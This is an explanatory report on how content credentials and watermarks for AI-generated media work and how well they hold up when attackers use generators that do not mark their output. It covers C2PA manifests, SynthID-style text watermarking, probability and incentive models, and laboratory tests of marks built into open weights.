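# What opt-in provenance and watermarking can do when attackers use generators that do not take part

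## How content credentials and watermarks work, and who has to take part

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. Two techniques carry most of that information for AI-generated pictures, sound and text. A content credential is a digitally signed record of origin and edits attached to a file. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, which a detector with the right key or software can find. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that grew out of projects led by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the open standard for content credentials. It wrote the standard for "global, opt-in, adoption". Individual companies provide watermarks, each with its own key. Whoever builds or runs the generator has to add the credential or watermark.

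Suppose someone makes two fake photographs of a railway bridge collapsing. For the first, they use a participating generator, a commercial image service that marks its output. A journalist who uploads the file to a checking site sees the name of the company that signed it, a statement that an AI tool made the picture, and a date. If a social network has stripped this credential from the file, the company's own detector may still find a watermark in the pixels.

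The second time, they use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They run it at home with no marking step, which makes it a non-participating generator. The journalist finds no credential and no watermark. She would find the same if the bridge had really collapsed and a passer-by had photographed it with a phone that does not sign its pictures. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) class a file as "indeterminate" when a checker cannot establish its provenance. They expect most files to have no usable result until credentials become more common.

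### Inside a content credential

The record is called a manifest. The C2PA specification gives the example of a photograph taken with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software first writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, a thumbnail and perhaps the location. According to *Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025), two kinds of assertion are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other ties the manifest to the file with a hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes by a fixed procedure. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

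The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number held by the signer. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact claim. A certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to a name. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type web browsers use to check a site's identity. Finally, the software embeds the whole manifest in the JPEG. If an editor later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest with a new hash and keeps the old manifest inside it as an "ingredient", which builds up a history of the picture.

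The checking tool confirms that the manifest follows the rules of the format, which makes it "well-formed". The manifest is "valid" if, in addition, nobody has altered it since the signing, and the certificate was in date and its issuer had not revoked it. The tool also recomputes the hash of the picture and compares it with the hash in the manifest. The manifest counts as "trusted" only if the issuer of the certificate is on the tool's trust list, the list of issuers whose signatures it accepts.

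Anybody can create a key, write themselves a certificate and sign a picture, and the signature will pass the mathematical check. The software library documented in docs.rs' *ValidationState* therefore returns one of three results, "invalid", "valid" or "trusted", and only "trusted" depends on somebody having vetted the issuer. C2PA runs an official trust list through a conformance programme, in which makers of cameras, software and certificates sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that they meet its requirements. Checking tools may also accept other lists, and a user may add individual signers to a private address book, so two tools that both work correctly can grade the same file differently.

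A trusted manifest with a matching hash proves that a particular key signed its statements and that the file has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. C2PA declines to judge whether provenance data is "true", and Young and colleagues point out that a manifest can contain arbitrary assertions, which the signature then protects. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes the signature as an assurance that the signed information is accurate, which is more than the standard offers. Even a true statement may cover less than a reader supposes. C2PA's own list covers issuers who certify hardware and software, so the name displayed will often be that of a camera maker or an AI company, neither of which was present when the photo was taken.

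How far a signature can be trusted also depends on where the signing happened. A key in a company's data centre is hard to steal, but a key inside a camera or laptop is in the hands of the person who may want to misuse it. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot give high-confidence results unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip. For this reason, certificates under the conformance programme now record a security level.

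The weakest point of a content credential is the link between the manifest and the picture. A screenshot copies the picture without the manifest, and many platforms discard attached data when they resize an upload. C2PA's remedy is a "durable" credential, for which the signer keeps a copy of the manifest in an online store and puts a watermark in the picture that leads back to it. A fingerprint, a rough numerical summary of how the picture looks, can also be used to find the copy. Young and colleagues worked out 60 combinations of results that a checker might meet when a signer in a secure data centre has used a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. Only 20 of them gave high confidence, and in all 20 the checker still had a manifest whose hash matched the file. The other 40 result from attacks and ordinary handling, even though the signer took part fully.

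### A text watermark, from key to score

Plain text loses its manifest when somebody copies and pastes it, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which describes the watermark the company adds to the output of its Claude models, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and normally a random number chooses between them. With the watermark on, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows about pi can recognise the digits in a record of the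 game.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that Dathathri, See and colleagues published in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Google's Gemini chatbot was already using the method when the paper came out.

1. The software feeds the key and the most recent tokens (four, in the published experiments) into a hash function and gets a number, the seed.
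2. The seed assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. This works like a coin toss for each word, except that anyone with the key can repeat the toss and get the same result.
3. The software draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. If one has a 1 and the other a 0, the 1 wins; if they tie, chance decides.

That tournament has a single round, but the full method uses several, with fresh coin tosses for each. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used thirty rounds. All candidates are drawn from the model's probabilities, so a word that the model would never have used cannot win. Averaged over many seeds, "overcast" and "grey" come up exactly as often as they would without the watermark.

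A detector needs the key and the text but not the model. At each position in the text, it rebuilds the seed from the preceding tokens and looks up whether the next token had a 1 or a 0, then averages the results. The share of 1s is higher in marked text than in text written without the key, where it is about half because the tosses have nothing to do with the writing.

How far the share of 1s rises above half depends on how evenly the model's probabilities are spread across the possible words. Consider one round of the tournament when two words are equally likely. Half the time both draws produce the same word, which has a 1 with probability one half. The other half of the time the draws differ, and the winner has a 1 three times in four, because it has a 1 if either word does. The overall share of 1s is therefore 62.5%. If one word instead has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the two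 draws almost always produce the same word, and the share of 1s is only 50.5%. The table shows what a detector could do in each case if its operator wanted to flag no more than one unmarked text in a hundred.

| Passage | 1s expected without the mark | 1s expected with it | 1s needed to flag | Marked passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, even choices | 100 | 125 | 117 | about 89% |
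| 20 tokens, even choices | 10 | 12.5 | 16 | about 8% |
| 200 tokens, 99-to-1 choices | 100 | 101 | 117 | about 1.4% |

*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, gives a formula for SynthID-Text that expresses the same test as a standard score. The score is the observed total minus the total expected by chance, divided by the spread that chance would produce. For the first row this is (125 − 100) ÷ 7.07, or about 3.5. The excess of 1s grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the spread grows only with its square root, so the watermark is much easier to detect in long passages. With 99-to-1 choices, reaching a score of 3.5 would take well over 100,000 tokens.

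Real systems get more from each token than this toy example, because thirty rounds give thirty readings per token. Each additional round helps less, since the earlier rounds have used up some of the model's freedom of choice. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID-Text can therefore also use a weighted average that gives later rounds less weight. Adding rounds doesn't help when the model has no choice of token. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Computer code carries less of the watermark than prose because it leaves the model fewer choices. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark.

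The seed depends only on the few tokens before each position, so a detector can rebuild the bits from any stretch of text that survives editing, as *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) notes in applying the method to genetic sequences. A paragraph cut from an essay therefore still has a readable watermark. But if the seed uses the previous four tokens, replacing one token spoils the reading at that position and the next four. Anthropic says light editing probably leaves some of the watermark and a complete rewrite removes it.

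### A detector can find only its own mark

A detector that uses Anthropic's key can estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text, but it cannot establish that a person wrote the text. It also cannot detect the watermark of another company's model, which will have a different key and perhaps a different method. A journalist who wanted to rule out every participating generator would need access to every company's detector. Even if none of them found a watermark, the text could still have come from a model that doesn't add one.

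A negative result can have several innocent explanations even when Claude wrote the text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, an Anthropic help page, lists short passages, heavy editing, paraphrase, and models that did not yet support marking when they produced the text. For six older models, the watermark may also be unreliable when a user changes the temperature or either of two related settings that control how the model samples its words. Programmers can have ordinary reasons to change these settings. Anyone can check a file for a Claude credential with a free tool, but the text detector is in private preview for regulators, police, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations.

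A positive result needs care too, because it shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Claude's translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word, so a human reporter's accurate article can be marked after Claude translates it into French. A threshold that catches more marked texts also flags more unmarked ones, so whoever sets it decides how many people are falsely accused. The table uses a 1% false positive rate, the rate at which Dathathri and colleagues compared methods. At that rate, a university that screened 10,000 honest essays would flag about a hundred.

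A company that runs a model can watermark its text with little effect on user ratings or speed. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. In a separate test on a smaller Google model, watermarking with thirty rounds added 0.57% to the time per token. They name coordination as the obstacle, because somebody has to apply the watermark when the text is generated, and they see no easy way to enforce that on open models that people run on their own machines. Anthropic and several other large providers now mark text to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but that obligation also has no effect unless it reaches whoever is running the generator.

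### Pictures and sound

Images and audio have more room for a watermark than text does. Software can slightly change millions of pixel values in a picture without anyone noticing, whereas every change to a text changes its wording. A program called an encoder adds a pattern of small changes to the pixels or sound wave, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern later. The pattern can hold a small amount of data, usually an identifying number that points to a fuller record such as a stored manifest. Young and colleagues distinguish fragile watermarks, which break at a mild change and so reveal tampering, from robust ones, which are supposed to survive compression, resizing and cropping. AI companies that want to label their output need the robust kind. Detection is probabilistic, so a decoder sometimes misses a watermark or reports one that isn't there. If only the company's staff have the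 decoder, the public cannot check for watermarks, but if everyone has it, an attacker can keep making small changes to a picture until the decoder stops detecting the mark, or use its results to learn how to fake the mark. Young and colleagues recommend using multiple watermarks or unique keys before a company opens its decoder to the public.

### Labelling the synthetic and certifying the authentic

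People use the same tools to label synthetic content and to certify authentic content. Labels tell viewers that a machine made a picture, while certification lets them confirm that a video comes from a particular broadcaster and that nobody has altered it since. C2PA's standard began with certifying authentic content, in a Microsoft prototype for news reports, and added labels for synthetic content later.

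Susser and colleagues write that a label on AI output should be difficult to remove, while a sign of authenticity should be difficult to forge. The requirements differ because someone passing off a fake photograph wants to remove its label, while a broadcaster wants to keep its signature. A credential that is lost when someone takes a screenshot is therefore a poor label for fakes, but a reasonable certificate for news if the broadcaster's audience can get the original file.

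Labelling and certifying also need different people to take part. Labelling works to the extent that the generators people use for deception apply marks, and anyone who can run a single capable model outside the scheme can make unmarked fakes. Certifying needs only the people who want to be believed, the platforms that keep the record, and viewers who look at it. A fraudster's refusal to join does not weaken a broadcaster's signature. But honest people without the equipment have no certificate to show, such as the citizens Young and colleagues mention who film human rights abuses on whatever device they have.

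Sources disagree about what a missing mark should mean. *Content Credentials* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, calls the technology "generally opt-in" and advises that a lack of provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since a creator may leave it out for privacy or because a device does not support it. Susser and colleagues observe that a platform that wants to deter people from stripping credentials has to treat missing credentials as a reason for suspicion, which makes sense only if practically all content, authentic and synthetic, carries them. Both points seem right, and together they imply that while adoption is partial, treating missing credentials as a sign of fraud will also cast suspicion on honest people, such as someone with an old phone that does not support them.

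### Four ways round, and who would take them

Using a downloaded model, as in the bridge example, is a case of substitution: the attacker switches from a participating generator to a non-participating one, so there is no mark to break. Young and colleagues sort attacks on provenance methods into misattribution, removal and denial of service (putting a checking service out of action). Substitution fits none of these categories, because all three involve doing something to a mark or to the system that reads it.

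Removal means stripping the mark from marked content. A screenshot is enough to remove a credential. To remove a hidden watermark, the attacker has to distort the picture or paraphrase the text, which damages the result to varying degrees.

A forged mark is a genuine-looking mark on content that should not carry it. It can make synthetic content look real or discredit real content. An attacker might sign a synthetic picture with a certificate stolen from a camera and include a statement that the camera took it. Young and colleagues describe a simple way to discredit a real photograph, in which the attacker uploads it to an AI editing tool, erases a trivial detail, and downloads the result. The tool correctly adds its credential and watermark, since AI did modify the picture. A checker that reads only the watermark and reports that AI made or modified the image then helps discredit the photograph,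 even though the attacker has broken no cryptography. As a defence, they propose that the checking site show the original thumbnail and the region that changed.

An attacker can imitate a trusted source without tampering with its credentials. They can publish from an account or web address that resembles the real one, obtain a certificate in a name that readers will mistake for the real one, or paste the small "Cr" icon of content credentials onto a picture that has none. The real source's signature remains secure, but it protects only readers who notice that it is missing or that the name beside it is slightly wrong.

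Which of these matters most depends on which of four kinds of attacker is involved. The careless user makes a picture with a popular tool and posts it as a joke or without comment, and others take it for real. This person doesn't try to remove marks, so any that the tool applied remain unless a platform strips them. The casual deceiver wants to fool an insurer or a classmate once and will spend some minutes on it, enough to take a screenshot or search for a removal tool. Organised criminals repeat the same fraud on many victims, so they can justify spending a day setting up an unmarked model that they will use for hundreds of attempts. A state has specialists and time, and may be able to steal signing keys or get into the systems that hold them. Young and colleagues expect attackers like this to defeat even the best available credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, and they hope to recover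 stripped credentials during incident response only against "unsophisticated adversaries/hobbyists".

That ranking by skill fits removal and forgery but fits substitution poorly. Stealing a certificate or scrubbing a robust watermark may take expertise, but running a downloaded model takes a suitable computer and some patience, and the resulting file is equally "indeterminate" whatever the attacker's skill.

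## Theory: what a missing mark can tell when attackers choose their tools

A journalist who finds no mark on the photograph of the bridge still has to decide how much to trust it. A missing mark is evidence only to the extent that real and synthetic pictures lack marks at different rates, and a short calculation shows how much it should change her confidence that the photograph is real.

Suppose she receives 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are synthetic. Call that share s, so s = 0.3. Coverage, c, is the share of the synthetic pictures with a mark that has survived and that she can read. Assume for now that nobody forges marks, so no real picture has one. If c is 0.6, she can pick out 180 of the 300 synthetic pictures by their marks. The remaining 820 consist of 120 synthetic pictures and 700 real ones, so the chance that an unmarked picture is synthetic is 120 ÷ 820, or about 15%. It was 30%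 before she looked. In general:

P = s(1 − c) / (s(1 − c) + 1 − s)

The numerator is the share of all pictures that are synthetic and unmarked, and the denominator adds the share that are real. The odds that a picture is synthetic start at 3 to 7, and a missing mark multiplies them by 1 − c.

Coverage depends on the reader's tools as well as on the generators, because each company's detector finds only that company's marks. If one company makes 40% of the synthetic pictures in the journalist's pile and nine in ten of its marks survive, using only that company's detector gives her a coverage of 0.36. A clean result then lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic from 30% to 22%. OpenAI's public checking tool covered only OpenAI's output at launch, and according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it gives no definite result when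 it finds nothing.

### Attackers have a coverage of their own

If all 300 synthetic pictures are attempts to deceive, their makers will have taken care to avoid marks. With a coverage of 0.1, the journalist can identify 30 of them, which leaves 270 among the 970 unmarked pictures. The chance that an unmarked picture is synthetic is then 28%, down from 30% before she checked for marks.

Audits usually measure an average over all kinds of content, which can hide this. Of the 300 synthetic pictures, say 250 are ordinary ones, such as adverts and jokes, and 50 were made to deceive. Seven in ten of the ordinary pictures have a readable mark, but only one in ten of the deceptive ones do. That makes 175 + 5 = 180 marked pictures, so average coverage is again 0.6, and an unmarked picture again has a 15% chance of being synthetic. But 45 of the 820 unmarked pictures are deceptive, which is 5.5%,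 compared with 5% of the whole pile. An unmarked picture is therefore much less likely to be synthetic than one picked at random from the pile, but slightly more likely to be deceptive. A missing mark raises the chance of deception whenever coverage of deceptive pictures is lower than the marked share of all pictures, real ones included, which is 18% here.

### Signing real pictures instead

Now suppose that nobody labels synthetic pictures, but some photographers and publishers sign real ones. Let a be the share of real pictures with a valid signature that survives, and assume that nobody can get such a signature onto a fake. Then all the fakes are unsigned, and the chance that an unsigned picture is synthetic is

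P = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − a))

With a = 0.05, 665 real pictures are unsigned along with the 300 fakes, so a missing signature raises the probability that a picture is fake only from 30% to 31%. With a = 0.95, only 35 real pictures are unsigned, and the probability rises to 90%.

| Share that carries the mark | Labelling fakes: chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic | Signing real pictures: chance that an unsigned picture is synthetic |
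|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 90% |

Although a missing label is reassuring and a missing signature is worrying, the more important difference is who controls the numbers. Attackers largely decide their own coverage and can push it towards zero by changing tools. They don't have this influence over *a*, which depends on honest photographers, camera makers and the platforms that keep or discard signatures. The second formula already assumes that every attacker stays out, so attackers gain nothing more by doing so and would have to forge a signature or imitate a trusted source instead.

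Signatures are also useful when adoption is too low for a missing one to mean anything. At 5% adoption, the 35 signed pictures are as well protected as they would be at 95%, because under these assumptions a valid signature rules out a fake whatever other people do. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues for marking authentic content at the device and calls AI watermarks "effectively useless" unless the vast majority of providers and users adopt them. The formulas support this preference for marking authentic content, at least for people who want to prove something about their own pictures.

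The journalist can do better by narrowing the class of pictures. Suppose 30% of clips showing a particular broadcaster's logo are fake. If the broadcaster signs 95% of its real clips and the signatures survive, an unsigned clip has a 90% chance of being fake, even if hardly anyone else signs anything. If platforms keep the signature on only a third of those signed clips, a, the share of real clips that still carry a signature, drops to 0.32, and the chance that an unsigned clip is fake drops to 39%.

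When both schemes run at once, a missing label lowers the odds that a picture is fake and a missing signature raises them. Together they multiply the odds by (1 − c) ÷ (1 − a). If 60% of fakes have labels and 60% of real pictures have signatures, the two effects cancel, and the chance that a picture with neither mark is fake is still 30%. The schemes have sorted 600 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, but the journalist knows no more about the other 400 than she did at the start.

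### The attacker's choice of generator

Suppose a fraudster wants to send an insurer a fake photograph of a dented car. In this example, which uses invented figures, a commercial image service that marks its output would bring in €250 per attempt on average, before any loss from the mark. A downloaded model makes slightly less convincing images and would bring in €200, but setting it up takes a weekend, which the fraudster values at €300. If the insurer detects a mark, the fraudster loses €400 through the refused payout and the trouble that follows.

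A one-off fraudster has to recover the whole €300 from one claim, while a gang planning 100 claims has to recover only €3 from each.

| Chance that the insurer reads the mark | Net gain per claim, marked service | Net gain, downloaded model | What the one-off fraudster does | What the gang does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €210 | −€100 for one claim, €197 each for 100 | Uses the marked service | Uses the marked service |
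| 20% | €170 | the same | Uses the marked service | Switches |
| 70% | −€30 | the same | Gives up | Switches |

An attacker stays with the participating generator as long as mL is smaller than D, where m is the chance that somebody reads the mark, L is the attacker's loss if they do, and D is how much more the attacker gains from the participating generator than from the unmarked tool, ignoring marks. Once mL exceeds D, marking deters attackers for whom the unmarked tool isn't worthwhile and moves the others to that tool.

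When the insurer doubles its success rate from 10% to 20%, it catches twice as many one-off frauds. But the gang, which had been having one in ten of its claims refused, switches to a generator that does not take part, and the insurer stops catching it. Switching costs the gang €13 per claim, and even perfect checks could not cost it more than D, which is €53. Coverage depends partly on how much insurers check, so a figure that researchers measured when few insurers checked may not hold once many do.

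A smaller quality gap makes switching more attractive. If the downloaded model improves until it brings in €245 before set-up, the gang's D shrinks to €8, and it switches as soon as the insurer can read more than 2% of marks. Set-up costs matter more to the one-off fraudster. If an app makes the improved model installable for €20 worth of effort, a single claim brings in €225 after set-up. Even this person then switches once the insurer reads more than about 6% of marks, and nobody gives up any more. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) predicts that smaller models will make it increasingly easy to generate images at home, which would reduce this set-up effort.

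Commercial services also refuse some requests. If a service won't make a sexual image of a real person, an attacker who wants one will look elsewhere whether or not the service marks its output. Low coverage among such images would then be a side effect of the refusals. (The case records later in this report list the tools attackers used.) Attackers can also strip the mark, so marking can add at most the effort of stripping it or switching tools, whichever is easier.

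A provider could increase L by putting the user's identity in the mark. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing that would identify a user, an organisation or a conversation, so detecting it shows that Claude was probably involved but doesn't identify the fraudster. A personalised watermark would point to an account. Susser and colleagues think this is feasible for video but much less so for text, and they warn that it would also be a surveillance tool. It would deter some one-off fraudsters, but it would also give everyone else who values privacy, including honest users, a reason to switch generators.

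All of this assumes that the attacker knows about marks and thinks about them, which the careless user does not.

### Concealing AI use on a platform

The nearest published model, in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), is about creators who earn money on a site such as YouTube. Each creator can work without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. A human-made piece has quality 1 and an AI-made piece has quality v. Viewers value a piece with an AI label at only a fraction f of its quality, and f differs between audiences. The platform's detector catches concealed AI use with probability β. A creator it catches incurs a penalty p and loses some trust, which multiplies the value of the piece by a further factor k.

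Among creators who use AI, concealing pays better than disclosing when f is below

[(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)]

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. If AI work is as good as human work and there is no penalty, the cut-off is 0.77, so a creator does better to conceal AI use if a label would reduce the piece's value by more than 23%. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the cut-off to 0.54. If AI quality then doubles and the penalty stays the same, the cut-off rises to 0.65, because the creator has more to gain from avoiding the label.

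The platform could raise the penalty, but it takes a commission on what creators earn, and catching them devalues content that brings in money. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform's most profitable penalty therefore eventually drops to zero as AI improves. They also find that mandatory disclosure always lowers creators' combined profit. Platforms may therefore have little financial reason to look for marks, though real platforms also have to consider regulators and their own reputations.

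The creators in Wu and colleagues' model want an audience, whereas a fraudster wants a victim's money. The model also assumes that the detector works equally well on every AI tool. A detector that reads marks has a β of zero against someone who has switched to a non-participating generator. Wu and colleagues do not allow β below one half, but the formula still works at zero. The cut-off becomes 1, so anyone whose audience discounts the label at all will conceal.

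### Why silence does not expose the attackers

Economists have a well-known argument that silence should reveal more than this. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed how buyers can learn the quality of goods even if no law makes sellers disclose it.

Suppose the quality of sellers' goods ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows their own figure and can prove it for free, but can't prove a false one. If everyone stays silent, buyers assume an average quality of 50, so every seller above 50 gains by offering proof. Buyers then realise that the remaining silent sellers average only 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to offer proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst sellers are silent and buyers assume that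 a silent seller's goods are of the lowest quality.

With signatures, the good news is that a picture is real. Each photographer who signs makes the remaining unsigned pictures look a little more suspect, as the right-hand column of the first table shows, which gives the next photographer more reason to sign. If this continued until every photographer signed, *a* would reach 1 and every unsigned picture would be fake.

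It is likely to stall because many honest people, such as those with old phones, have no proof to offer, and a reader cannot tell them from people who refused to sign. If only half of real pictures come from equipment that can sign, a cannot exceed 0.5, and suspicion of an unsigned picture cannot rise above 46%, even if everyone who can sign does so.

Proving that a picture is real can also require a new camera and expose the person who took it. If one picture in a hundred is fake, a signature lowers a reader's suspicion only from 1% to zero, and hardly anyone would buy a camera for that. The benefit is much larger where fakes are common or a picture is likely to be disputed. But someone who films police violence, and who may benefit most from being believed, may also be most endangered by a record of which device was used and where.

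In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers notice when a seller stays silent and know that the seller chose to. But a reader who never looks for a signature concludes nothing from its absence, and a platform that strips credentials makes signed work look unsigned. (The experiments described later cover how people actually respond to missing labels.) Sellers in these models also cannot lie, whereas an attacker with a stolen key or a deceptively similar name can produce something that passes for proof.

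Unravelling depends on people with good news disclosing it, which exposes those who stay silent. Labels on AI content don't start this process. Such a label is bad news for anyone trying to deceive, so the attacker leaves it off, and the honest photographer has no label to add. Both pictures therefore arrive unlabelled. To distinguish a real picture, the honest photographer needs a signature, which is a way of certifying real pictures and has the same limits.

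Unravelling has a better chance in a closed setting. An insurer could require claimants to take photographs in its own signing app. Every claimant with a phone could then sign, no social network would handle the file, and the insurer would check each signature. With a close to 1, an unsigned photograph would be a good reason to question the claim. But a claimant could use the app to photograph a fake on a screen, so the insurer would still need a way to check whether the photograph shows a real car or a picture of one.

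### Why companies hesitate to mark

Coverage also depends on the companies that run generators, and for years many of them had reasons to leave text unmarked. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, and 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. People often don't do what they tell surveys they will, but a company that expected even a fraction of that drop in use would hesitate to add watermarks before its rivals did.

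If only one of two competing companies marks its output, it loses some customers to the other. If both mark, neither loses customers to its rival, although some may still leave for a model they can run at home. Each would accept marking if it were sure the other would do the same, but neither wants to do it alone. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a "broken incentive model", because the provider bears the burden while the public gets the benefit. They doubt that regulation can fully fix it, because some companies are in unregulated countries and people can run open models on their own machines.

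A company can get credit for a watermark without making it very useful. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that announcing a watermark satisfies public demand cheaply, particularly if nobody outside the company can test it. But a secure detector costs money to run. They add that political uncertainty discourages investment, citing the US executive order on AI that one administration issued and the next rescinded.

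OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives non-commercial reasons why the company was still weighing a text watermark it had already developed. The watermark was highly accurate and withstood local changes such as paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by running the text through a translation system or another model, or by having the model insert a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a language that is not their own. These concerns are reasonable, but they support the same decision as the company's commercial interest, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

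Regulation changes a company's incentives by binding its rivals at the same time. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic and several other major AI companies. Anthropic marks text worldwide for now because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI marks text by default only for eligible users in the EU, while customers who use its models through the programming interface can opt in anywhere. The competitive argument would predict this, since the default applies only where the law also binds OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* has a different emphasis, calling text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

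Honest customers may switch too. After Anthropic's announcement, analysts at the research firm Gartner wrote that transparency rules could lead more employees to use AI tools their employer has not approved, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* raises a similar concern, that visible labels on every generated image could drive users to providers that ignore the law. These switches would give unmarked services more money to improve.

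Some companies do have their own reasons to mark AI output. Susser and colleagues expect businesses that buy AI services to welcome watermarks because they show how much use the business gets from those services, even if employees object. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use watermarks to keep their own models' output out of future training data. Users need not notice these marks, and the developer can keep the detector private, but a mark that only the developer can read does not increase coverage for a journalist.

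### What it is worth to stop casual misuse

Willison concludes that watermarking is ineffective and bad for the company that does it, because a determined cheat can choose from several capable models that don't watermark. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, accepts much of this but still thinks watermarks are worthwhile. Evading them takes some technical skill, so policymakers could realistically aim to have most AI content marked while conceding that the most sophisticated actors will evade watermarking. He expects watermarks to be of limited use in elections and disasters, when people must decide quickly and malicious actors can choose a model that doesn't watermark.

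The insurance example supports him as long as unmarked tools are a nuisance to set up. At a 20% reading rate, the one-off fraudster stays with the marked service and the insurer catches one such claim in five. That saves real money, even though the gang has switched to an unmarked tool. Susser and colleagues make a related argument about scale: individual watermarks may be easy to defeat, but the work of defeating them across a large volume of content may deter some misuse. This applies better to removal than to substitution, because an attacker who has installed an unmarked model needs almost no extra effort for each further picture.

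Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much synthetic content a platform carries, as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease. If 18% of pictures have marks and average coverage is 0.6, about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30% are synthetic. They argue that persuading a few large providers would be enough for this, because self-hosted models would produce very little unmarked output by comparison. The method needs an independent estimate of coverage, and it counts adverts and jokes much better than frauds. For the earlier pile of 1,000 pictures, it would correctly estimate that 300 were synthetic but would not show that 50 were deceptive.

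Whether marks help the journalist overall depends on what she does with the unmarked pictures. Suppose she investigates any picture with more than a 20% chance of being synthetic. Without a marking scheme, each of the 1,000 pictures has a 30% chance, so she investigates them all. With the scheme, she reads that average coverage is 0.6, calculates a 15% chance for the unmarked pictures, and accepts them. If all 300 synthetic pictures are deceptive and have a coverage of 0.1, she catches 30 fakes and accepts 270. If she had used the attackers' coverage instead, she would have calculated 28% and investigated all 970 unmarked pictures, 30 fewer than without the scheme.

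## Laboratory tests: marks in public weights, removed marks and forged marks

Coverage in practice depends partly on how well marks withstand people altering a model, editing its output or copying a mark onto something else. Researchers have tested this in the laboratory, mostly on text and pictures.

### Marking code that a user can leave out

The first public release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022, came with a few lines of code that watermarked pictures by changing their pixels after the model had produced them. Anyone who ran the software on their own computer could leave out those lines, and the model would work just as well.

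A text watermark such as SynthID-Text has the same weakness once the model is public, even though it acts while the model generates text. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, determine only the probability of each next token. Separate code draws the token, and the tournament is part of that code. Users of Google's Gemini can't change the code because it runs on Google's servers. People who download a model run the code themselves and can replace the tournament with an ordinary random draw. For this reason, *Mark Your LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires an open-weight model's watermark to be in the weights.

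### Building the mark into the weights

Developers can train a model's weights to produce marked output, which leaves no separate marking step for users to skip. Stable Signature, a method from 2023, does this for images. Many image generators first create a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder turns into pixels. Stable Signature retrains the decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden string of bits. Users can't leave out the decoder, because the model needs it to produce a picture, but they can retrain it or use one from an unmarked release of the same model.

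For language models, developers have tried distillation and weight editing. In distillation, they train a second model to imitate one with an ordinary watermark, until the second model favours the same words without any marking code. In weight editing, they add a small secret pattern to some of the weights. This slightly shifts the model's choice of words, and the detector looks for the shift.

Such a mark has to survive ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks. People who download a model often train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), combine its weights with another model's (merging), or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantization).

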